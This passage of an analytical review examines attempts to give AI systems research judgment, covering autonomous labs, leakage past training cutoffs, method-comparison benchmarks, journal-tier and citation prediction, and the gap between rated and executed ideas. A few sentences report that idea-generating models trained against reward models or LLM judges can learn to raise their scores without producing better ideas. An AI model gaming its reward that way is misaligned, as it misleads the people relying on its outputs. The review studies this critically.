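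The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), explains how A-Lab works. Models trained on published recipes propose up to five ways to make a target compound, by analogy with similar materials. Robots mix and heat the powdered ingredients, then record how the product scatters X-rays. Other models use the X-ray pattern to estimate which compounds the product contains. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, a planning program works out which reactions took place and picks ingredients that should avoid the unhelpful reactions.

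For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipe formed intermediate compounds that had little energy left to drive the final reaction, about 8 units on the team's scale. The program found a route that left 77 units, and the yield rose by about 70%.

Doubts about the claims appeared within days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. They also objected that the predicted structures gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, elements often share positions, so a supposedly new, ordered compound may be a known material in which the elements are mixed.

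The builders responded with an *Author Correction*. They explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and removed the word "novel" from the title. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis after publication. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

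The correction concedes much of the argument about novelty but defends most of the identifications. Identification matters more for learning, because a program can learn from making a known material but not from mistaking one material for another. A-Lab stops searching once its analysis identifies the target as the main product, so a mistaken identification would end the search and record a bad recipe as a good one.

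A-Lab can also fail to correct a false reading, because it skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from reactions it has already observed. It had a list of 88 such reactions in this study, and using the list can remove up to 80% of the possible recipes. But if the analysis mistook one intermediate compound for another, the program might skip a recipe that would have worked, and so never run the test that could expose the error.

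Even if its measurements are correct, A-Lab is only modest evidence for learning from feedback. Recipes modelled on the published literature produced 30 of the 36 successes. The literature models supplied a first guess, as the chemists' knowledge did in the online game. The feedback loop then improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which every literature-based recipe had produced nothing.

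### The Chalmers yeast system

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that tests biological hypotheses, whereas the loops above search for a better material or a higher yield. The team, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, started with about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast. A program found 735 logical rules in these facts, such as which genes, when deleted, make the yeast sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then linked the rules to measured levels of amino acids in yeast strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, each weighted by the strength of the link.

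The system selected hypotheses by weight, and a language model designed experiments to test them. Robots grew yeast with a chemical that stresses it, an added amino acid, both or neither. A typical hypothesis was that extra arginine would make yeast more sensitive to caffeine, and it did.

Most of the predictions were wrong. The researchers list nine hypotheses, one of which they checked against existing data. The yeast's resistance clearly changed in six cases, but only three of those changes were in the predicted direction, as many as random guessing would get right on average. Nine cases are too few to judge the weights. The team also didn't test a random sample of the 1,933 hypotheses, so nobody knows whether the highly weighted ones were better than the rest.

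The system did use its failures. When glutamate did not affect formic acid stress as predicted, a model searched that experiment's chemical measurements for substances that tracked growth better. It identified aminoadipate, which partly protected the yeast in a new experiment. Later the system proposed that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid. The aminoadipate experiment had already included proline as a control, and those results contradicted the hypothesis, so the team could give the hypothesis a low priority without another test.

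People prepared solutions, moved some plates between machines and reviewed each experiment for safety. They also set the scope of the search, which the researchers describe as the only intellectual input the system needs. That input was considerable and included the decision to test only the most common type of hypothesis, which links a nutrient to the yeast's resistance to a stressful chemical. Ross King, the senior author, told The Brighter Side of News that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities (*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*).

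### From candidates to problems

In each of these laboratories, people decided what counted as success and what the program could try. Roche's chemists chose the reaction and wrote the list of 88,000 conditions. A-Lab could not regrind a failed product and heat it to a higher temperature. When the researchers did this by hand, they made two more of the targets. These cases are therefore evidence that a machine can learn to rank options within a problem, but in none of them did a machine learn which problem to work on.

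Extending the method to whole projects would require a measure of how similar two projects are, because a Gaussian process predicts an untested candidate's result from the results of similar candidates. Chemists can compare two solvents by their physical properties, but two research ideas may have no measurable properties in common, which is also an obstacle for a simple formula.

These programs also learn much less from one problem to the next than a researcher does. Roche's program began its second nickel reaction with no data from the first. Only the chemists' list of conditions carried over, because it had worked well before. But starting afresh had an advantage, because the choice of ligand, which had hardly mattered in the first reaction, was critical in the second.

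## Training on the scientific record up to a cutoff date

The programs in these laboratories start each new problem with few results or none. The scientific literature holds results on many thousands of problems, and a model can learn from it without running any experiments. To find out whether such a model has acquired judgment, researchers pick a cutoff date, train the model on the literature from before that date, and test it on research that appeared afterwards. A model that can pick the better ideas of 2025 after training on papers through 2024 may also be able to pick the better ideas of next year.

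*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking about events that haven't happened yet and then waiting. For research ideas, that could take years. A historical cutoff gives thousands of answers at once because they already exist, but this also means they can reach the model in several ways.

### How the future leaks in

The first leak comes from pretraining, because the text a language model learns from before fine-tuning may include the test papers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) sorts questions by whether their answers became known before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model may remember the earlier answers but has to work out the later ones. A higher score on the earlier questions suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a model also knows less about the background to events long after its cutoff.

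Developers' stated training cutoffs are only approximate. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, includes documents from the US Federal Reserve's policy committee only up to a year before the model's stated cutoff. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that a model can also have learned facts from after its stated cutoff. Telling a model to ignore later facts doesn't solve the problem. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), the model may avoid mentioning those facts while its forecasts still benefit from them. A cleaner remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a fixed date. Such models exist, but a small one may have learned too little to judge research.

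Search can also leak later information. Many systems look up related papers before they answer, and their builders restrict the search to earlier dates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions and found that later information often got through and substantially inflated forecasting scores. Some pages carry the wrong date, and even a correctly dated page can hint at later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021.

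Descriptions written with hindsight are harder to detect. Suppose a researcher tries a method because it is fast, then learns from her experiments that it works because it ignores mislabelled data. Her paper will probably present it as a method for ignoring mislabelled data, so a summary that omits all the results can still reveal what she learned from them.

Finally, the choice of test questions can give away the answers. If someone asks whether an obscure new method beat the standard one, it's probably because somebody published a paper about the new method, and people rarely publish methods that do worse.

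### Predicting which method wins

Wen and colleagues took their pairs of ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, extracted the competing methods and their scores from each paper, then summarised each method without its results. Papers often describe older methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarised those methods from the papers that introduced them. The scores for both methods in a pair come from the same paper, because scores from different papers may reflect different experimental settings. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the test pairs against the original papers, and four rounds of cross-checking reduced the share of wrong labels from 11% to 2.5%.

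A cutoff of 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training text ends, separates the 6,000 training pairs from the 1,585 test pairs. The system also searches for related papers from before that date. On 600 of the test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Abstracts alone made it favour older ideas.

Fine-tuning on the outcome labels raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the full test set from 51.9% to 77.0%. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model whose training text ends in 2021, only from 45.0% to 53.7%. The labels therefore seem to help most when a model has already been trained on a good deal of recent research.

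Wen and colleagues also tried teaching GPT-4.1 to reason before answering. The model wrote several explanations for each training pair, and they trained it on explanations that had led to the right answer. Its accuracy was then 48.0%, no better than before. They suspect that the explanations were unsound. A model that is nearly guessing will reach the right answer about half the time, so many of the explanations selected this way will have reached it by chance.

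For the comparison with people, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs in their own specialities. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and the majority decided. The panels were right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, both figures are very uncertain. The standard error of the system's score is

√(0.644 × 0.356 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.071

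and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 50% to 78%. The panels' interval runs from 34% to 63%.

The system's lead of seven pairs could be luck. Because the system and the panels judged the same pairs, the test of significance depends on how often one was right and the other wrong. The lead would be statistically significant only if the panels were right and the system wrong on at most one pair. We would expect about eight such pairs if the system's mistakes were unrelated to the panels'.

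Only the system faced the stricter swapped-order rule, so the comparison may understate its lead. But the human score is higher than the panels' if we take only the best expert on each topic, at 60.0%, or 27 of the 45 pairs. That score is inflated, because Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their answers to the same pairs.

The 77.0% result on the full test set is much more certain, with an interval of only about two points either way, or somewhat wider if many pairs share a paper. The system has clearly learned to predict something, but it may not be the quality of ideas.

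### Whose method is it?

Authors usually publish a method because it beat the alternatives in their own tests, and they may have tuned it more carefully. If a paper's own method wins in 80% of pairs, a judge that simply recognises that method and picks it every time will score 80%, and the swapped-order rule won't detect this.

Wen and colleagues' best evidence that their system doesn't just favor newer ideas is their recency test. A paper's own method is usually the newer idea in a test pair, so they split the pairs into those where the newer idea won, those where the older idea won, and those where the two appeared within three months of each other. A judge that always picked the newer idea would get every pair wrong where the older idea won. Their system was about equally accurate in all three groups, so it can't be relying mainly on age.

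But an idea's age doesn't reliably show whose method it is, since two ideas can appear in the same month when only one belongs to the paper's authors. The authors may also describe their own method in more detail, and the system did somewhat better when the winner had the more detailed description (77.9%) than when it didn't (70.6%). Wen and colleagues take GPT-3.5's weak result as evidence against easy shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that depends on recognising the standard methods of 2023, because the model's knowledge ends in 2021.

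Other tests found only moderate biases. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions, but adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest features that the system might be using, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. For 34 features, the system scored below 62% when the winner had less of the feature. These features often concerned how complex or specialised an idea was.

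The most independent check used unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, language-processing experts and an AI system proposed new ways to prompt language models, and other researchers carried out 35 of the proposals, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the method it was meant to improve on and removed ties. Their system picked the better method in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 80%. Using unpublished ideas keeps the system from relying on remembered results and avoids the bias toward successful papers, but the sample is too small to rule out guessing. Every pair also compares a new idea with an old one, so a system that always chose the new idea, or always the old one, would score whatever share of the pairs that side won.

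The researcher's ten ideas are all new and her own. A system trained on pairs from published papers could estimate whether each would beat the standard method, but it has had much less training in ranking untried ideas against each other.

### A follow-up with smaller models

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its labels from a different source, PapersWithCode, a now-closed website that ranked methods from many papers on the same benchmark. The team made 11,488 pairs from the site's language-processing rankings, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. Because the paired methods come from different papers, no single author chooses both the method and its rival, but this brings back the differences in experimental settings that Wen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

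Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba small enough to run on a single graphics card, was trained in two ways. Supervised training on the labels raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. In the second method, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. A first round of training on explanations taken from papers gave only 37.5%. Reinforcement learning, which added 3 points for a right answer and subtracted 3 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for format, then raised accuracy to 71.4%. GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 61.1% with no training on the pairs. Written reasoning can therefore come close to direct prediction, provided that training continues after the model has learned to imitate explanations.

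The training and test ideas come from the same years, so the 77.1% does not measure how well the model forecasts later research. A model trained on winners from 2021 has hindsight when it judges a pair of ideas from 2019.

Mule and colleagues built a second test of 705 pairs from papers of 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The supervised model scored 45.7%, and the two main reinforcement-trained models scored 48.4% and 49.1%. Random answers would score 25% under the swapped-order rule, so the models still had some skill in these fields. The reinforcement-trained models' lead over the supervised model is small enough to be chance.

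The test changes the field, the period and the style of the descriptions at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the fall. GPT-5 also dropped by 15 points, compared with 31 for the supervised model, which suggests that about half of the supervised model's fall came from harder questions. Even this test isn't a clean forecast, because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training data may include papers from 2024.

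The models also transferred to Wen and colleagues' test pairs without any training on them. The best one scored 67.5%, well above chance but below the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's 77.0%. However, its explanations often shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Most of the trained models strongly favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs in Mule and colleagues' own test. Newer methods are often better, so favouring them is a sensible way to predict a ranking, but it can't help anyone choose between equally new ideas.

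### Predicting the next paper

A model can also generate the idea that researchers had next, rather than choose between two ideas. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify, for each of about 17,800 papers, two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined. A second model receives summaries of the two earlier papers and generates the later paper's main insight. A language model judge then rates how closely this output matches the actual insight, from 1 to 10.

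They trained a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, with the judge's rating as the reward. The training set contained 10,335 language-processing papers dated before July 2023, and the test set contained 7,504 later papers from many fields. The average rating rose from 4.75 to 5.97, with gains in every field. Training the model to imitate the correct answers gave an average of only 5.01, and Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.43. On the judge's scale, a 5 or 6 means partial overlap that misses at least one core mechanism or misaligns assumptions, so the trained model typically came close to the idea but did not fully match it.

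The cutoff applied to this training but not to Qwen3's pretraining, which may have included many of the test papers. He-Yueya and colleagues also dated each paper by its latest revision, so a 2022 paper corrected in late 2023 would count as new. Memory of the test papers can't explain the improvement by itself, because the model already had any such memory before this training, but the training may have taught it to use that memory better.

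Giving the model the parent papers is a more serious use of hindsight, because a researcher in 2023 didn't know which two papers someone would later combine. A thousand recent papers make 499,500 possible pairs, and finding a fruitful one is a large part of having the idea. He-Yueya and colleagues deliberately leave this step out, so their result is evidence that a model can learn to combine two papers after someone has identified them as a promising pair.

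### Matching what a community did

*IdeaTaste* gives the models no such hint. It collected papers published up to the end of 2025 in four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched this collection and wrote proposals, which *IdeaTaste* compared with 11,566 papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026.

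A language model breaks each proposal and paper into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It then checks which parts a proposal shares with the most similar papers. Rare agreements count for more. If a share p of the 2026 papers agree with another 2026 paper on some part, that part has the weight

weight = −log₂ p

In the field of machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper but only 4% share an approach. Rarer matches get more weight, about 1.8 for a shared problem and 4.6 for a shared approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much.

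The 2026 papers share about 12% of their weighted content with one another, which is the human level. The agents' proposals covered only about 2%, or 18% of the human level. The agents did better in choosing which literature to cite (26%). Writing up to 17 times as many proposals hardly narrowed the gap.

Leakage doesn't seem to have helped the agents. The two models that finished training before 2026 matched more ideas than the four that might have seen the papers (26% of the human level against 14%). A sharper test compares papers from before and after Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training cutoff in March 2026. Relative to the human level, the model did better on the earlier papers in only 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. Humans had an unfair advantage over the agents, because authors in 2026 could read each other's new work and the agents could not.

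A low match with the research community's choices would indicate poor taste only if the community had chosen well. Researchers also follow fashion, funding and the equipment they already have, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. *IdeaTaste* uses "taste" descriptively and says that a high match doesn't by itself imply better research. In Go, too, predicting experts' moves was a different skill from playing well.

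In the same study, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

The reviewers rated proposals with no human counterpart as less likely to succeed (46.6) than proposals that matched a paper (54.2). *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people overlooked. That may be right, but it rests on experts' forecasts of success, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study forecast no better than chance. The human papers also had an advantage because they described finished work, from which their authors could drop whatever had failed. Nobody has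 carried out the unmatched proposals.

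## Learning from experts' verdicts, citations or measured results

An idea can win experts' praise, publication in a leading journal and hundreds of citations, and still perform no better than the method it was meant to replace. Anyone who trains a model to have taste must choose one of these outcomes as the label, and the model can at best learn to predict that outcome.

| Label | When it becomes available | What a perfect predictor would tell a researcher | What the label misses |
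|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of a proposal | Before anyone does the work | Which ideas these experts will like | Whether the experts are right |
| The journal that published the paper | After the results | How prestigious a journal will take the finished work | Papers that nobody published |
| Citations | Over the years after publication | How often other researchers will cite the work | Useful work that few people cite |
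| Measured result | When the experiment ends | Whether the idea beats its rival on that test | Whether the question was worth asking |

### Copying researchers' judgments

To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals on AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

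At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. When Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with researchers outside that discussion rose to 68%. Requiring the two scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement by about 15 more percentage points. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match its labels 77% of the time.

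The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, because with 92 pairs the standard error of a guesser's score is about 5 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would still expect the best to score close to 60%. Fable 5 was probably not just guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and rose by as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

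Baig and colleagues put some of the ratings in the prompt as examples, rather than training a model on them. This helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

The recorded discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. More careful reading could settle the disagreements caused by misreading, and experiments could settle those about facts, but neither would settle those about weighting.

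A developer can avoid that last problem by copying one researcher at a time. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. They trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings and tested each model on requests it had not seen. Leaving out ties, the two models correctly ordered 77% and 80% of their own researcher's pairs of ideas, but each also correctly ordered about 75% of the other researcher's pairs. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both people, and learning one person's particular taste added only about 2 to 5 percentage points.

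Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model to write ideas. The two researchers compared these ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the tailored ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Together that is 60%, with an interval from about 48% to 72%, so the preference could be due to chance.

During training, a second judge also scored the tailored model's ideas, deducting points for faults such as repackaging old work or presenting hoped-for results as facts. Gu and colleagues tested how much each part mattered in a third system, trained to suit the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra preferred the full version to one trained without the learned taste in 51 of 76 pairs, and to one trained without the second judge in 69 of 76. General checks on quality mattered more than the learned taste, partly because without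 them a model can learn to get higher scores from its reward model without producing better ideas.

### Can a copy be better than its teachers?

A common objection to this kind of training is that a model cannot surpass the experts it imitates. Training rewards the model for agreeing with them, whether or not they are right, so the model would learn to repeat their mistakes and, unless it copied them perfectly, add some of its own.

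One reply is that much of what experts get wrong is inconsistency, which a copy can leave out, as Goldberg's formulas did for clinical psychologists. TASTE gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose the researchers share a view of each pair, but each of them independently expresses it only with probability p, because of misreadings and moods. Two of them agree when both express the shared view or neither does:

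p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives a p of about 0.87, so a model that always gave the shared view would match the labels 87% of the time, ten points more often than another researcher would. It would be better than each researcher it learned from at predicting the others' labels, without having any information they lack.

A model can learn better judgment from many reviewers than from one. If five reviewers each judge 60% of ideas correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is correct 68% of the time. A model trained on all their verdicts could learn to reproduce that vote instead of any one reviewer's judgment. This stops working when reviewers make the same mistakes. If all five overrate fashionable topics, the majority vote will overrate them too, and the model will learn to do the same.

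The objection also depends on the experts knowing no more than the model does. That is true when they rate a proposal, but a journal's reviewers have read the results, and the people who cite a paper may have tried its method. A model that learns to predict these later verdicts from the idea alone is learning what experts think in hindsight, and it may predict this better than the same experts could have in advance. The objection is therefore strongest against training on ratings of untried proposals, and even there it applies only to consistent mistakes that experts share.

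### Journal decisions

The largest test of pooling uses the decisions of academic journals. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that individual reviewers barely agree, but that a field's journals still sort papers into a fairly stable hierarchy because they combine thousands of reviewers' judgments. They divided the journals in eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A program reduced each published article to a pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Models then had to name the journal's tier from the pitch. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

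In management research, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,479 pitches and tested them on 120 articles published after June 2025. The best fine-tuned model, the small Qwen3-4B, was right 59.2% of the time. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, and 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. The majority vote among those who rated the same pitch was right 41.6% of the time, excluding 31 pitches with tied votes. In the other seven fields, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, but those fields had no human panels.

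A cheap model can name papers' tiers more accurately than journal editors without having learned the field's taste better, because naming a tier takes both ranking the papers and knowing where the boundaries lie. Suppose an editor places every paper one tier too high, except those that already belong at the top. She never puts a worse paper above a better one, but she is right about only one tier in four, which is no better than guessing.

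The untrained models had this kind of problem. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Opus 4.6 put 87% of the papers in a single tier. When they only had to say which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on this task from 76.0% to 84.3%, so it improved ranking by about eight points, much less than the tier results suggest. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a researcher who has ten ideas and needs to rank them.

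The editors also seem to have found it harder to assign papers to tiers than to compare them. They agreed moderately on which papers were better but hardly at all on which tier a paper belonged to. Gong and colleagues didn't report a pairwise test of the editors, so the model's lead over the editors in ranking might be much smaller than 18 points.

It is also unclear how much the label reflects the idea. Editors accept a paper partly for its data and results, which the pitch leaves out, but the pitch keeps the framing, which authors write with a journal in mind. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had apparently learned to recognise how papers in top journals are presented. The larger one had learned something that still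 worked with most of that presentation removed, though this may include the topics those journals favour.

The models learned mostly field-specific patterns. GPT-4.1 trained on management papers averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields. The patterns also went out of date. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent papers, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions. The model trained on older decisions also classified about 50% too many papers as exceptional.

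Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such models may inherit the journals' bias against novel work. Pooling cannot remove that bias if most reviewers share it. The models are also trained only on papers that some journal accepted, so they learn nothing from ideas that every journal rejected.

### Predicting citations

Journal tiers record one decision per paper, while citations keep accumulating afterwards and exist for millions of papers in every science. Gong and colleagues object that citations also reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues tried to remove some of these influences by comparing only similar papers.

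They started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but not with one that had 15. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

For every pair, Scientific Judge writes a group of answers, each with its own reasoning, and each answer earns 1 or 0. Training adjusts the model according to how far each reward is from the group's average:

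advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two right answers. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. These pairs are easier than those used in training, because the two papers' citation counts differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. Under the swapped-order rule, the best version of Scientific Judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model not trained on these pairs, scored 81.6%.

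That lead amounts to 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Still, Scientific Judge started as a fairly small open model (Qwen3-30B), and training on citations brought it level with a leading model. GPT-5.4 had reached the same level through general training, so citation labels are not the only way to acquire this skill. Tong and colleagues didn't test whether the labels would also improve a model that was already that good.

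Both models may have read about the best-known papers in this test, so Tong and colleagues built a second test from 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than any in the training data. Scientific Judge scored 83.1% on it, compared with 71.7% for the same model before training. The improvement remained on only the papers that appeared after the original model's release, so memory cannot explain it.

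They also trained a version on computer science alone and tested it in other fields. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. Training on all fields had raised accuracy to 81.2% in physics and 89.7% in mathematics, so training on computer science alone produced between a third and two-fifths of that improvement. The full training set also contained almost ten times as many pairs, so some of the remaining gap may come from the amount of data rather than its subject.

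Training on citations also made Scientific Judge better at predicting reviewers' opinions. On 611 pairs of submissions to a major machine-learning conference, its accuracy at picking the paper with the higher review score rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. This makes it less likely that the judge had learned only what becomes popular. But reviewers and readers may be impressed by the same things, such as a fashionable topic or a confident abstract, so agreement between them doesn't prove that either is right.

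Fame is a less likely explanation for the gain, because training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when Tong and colleagues paired papers linked to the same university researcher or papers on closely similar topics.

### Why TastyBench gave the opposite result

In TastyBench, Mahajan and colleagues found that language models could hardly predict citations. The researchers ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, by how many citations each gained per month over its first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, and other models then compared the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped.

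Tong and colleagues trained their judge and Mahajan and colleagues did not, but training can't fully explain the difference. Reasonably large and recent models scored between about 70% and 82% on Tong and colleagues' test without that training, so the tests themselves must differ.

The main difference is probably what the models could read. Scientific Judge rated finished work from abstracts, which usually report the results, whereas TastyBench gave the models only an idea. When Mahajan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, it put about 68% of pairs in the right order.

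TastyBench's pairs were also harder. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations and covered much the same subject. Mahajan and colleagues ranked every paper, including near-ties of the kind that Tong and colleagues left out. The result is much less certain because there were so few papers.

A researcher choosing between ten untried ideas faces a task closer to the one in TastyBench, because she has no results to show the judge and her ideas probably concern similar subjects. The 82.7% is therefore a poor guide to how well Scientific Judge would advise her. Someone could train a model to predict citations from ideas with the results removed, as Gong and colleagues did for journal tiers, but TastyBench tested only models without such training.

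### From judge to generator

Tong and colleagues then trained Scientific Thinker on 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, rewarding it based on how often its follow-up ideas won in a tournament. The judge was a smaller version of Scientific Judge that had scored 77.3% on the main test.

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Thinker against the model it had started from by giving both 200 other papers from the same months. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which of the two resulting ideas had more potential impact. Scientific Thinker's ideas won 81.5% of the comparisons.

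Most of this success did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citation data, the resulting model had a win rate of 73.0%. Without any benefit from training, the rate would have been about 50%, so 23 of the 31.5 points gained did not require citation labels, and the labels added the other 8.5. On 200 papers published later in the year, the labels added 12.5 points, raising the win rate from 70.5% to 83.0%.

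In the tournament, Scientific Thinker may have learned mainly to write ideas that language models rate highly. One language model gave the rewards and three others gave the marks, and all four may favor the same features, such as ambitious claims or a detailed plan. The judge was also trained on abstracts of finished papers, which describe real results, but here it rated abstracts for work that nobody has carried out. The 81.5% win rate therefore shows how the models rated the ideas, not how much impact the ideas would have.

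### When people carry out the ideas

Human experts' ratings can go wrong in the same way. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed 43 ideas for new ways to prompt language models from proposal to finished experiment. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Experts had already rated the proposals in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then assigned each idea at random to a researcher who had chosen its general topic. These researchers could adjust details such as the choice of data, but not the method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the resulting papers without knowing whether a person or the system had produced each idea.

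| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, experts rated the AI's significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four, although with only 43 projects these differences could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The people who carried out the AI's ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on average, which may explain a little of the drop, but reviewers found their code just as good and their experiments just as faithful to the proposal.

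The first raters had to imagine the results, and they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". The later reviewers could see that a method hardly beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or hadn't been compared with stronger methods. Some of the AI's plans were also impractical. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and six included evaluations by human judges that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

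A model trained to copy the first ratings would have learned to prefer the AI's ideas. Averaging more raters would not have prevented this, because the raters as a group made the mistake. The objection to imitation holds in this case, and only a label from doing the work could have corrected the mistake.

The ratings were not much better at predicting which ideas within each group would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 for the AI's ideas and 0.6 for the human ones, so the study doesn't prove that ratings are useless. The later scores are also still opinions, though of finished experiments, so disagreement among those reviewers would weaken any correlation.

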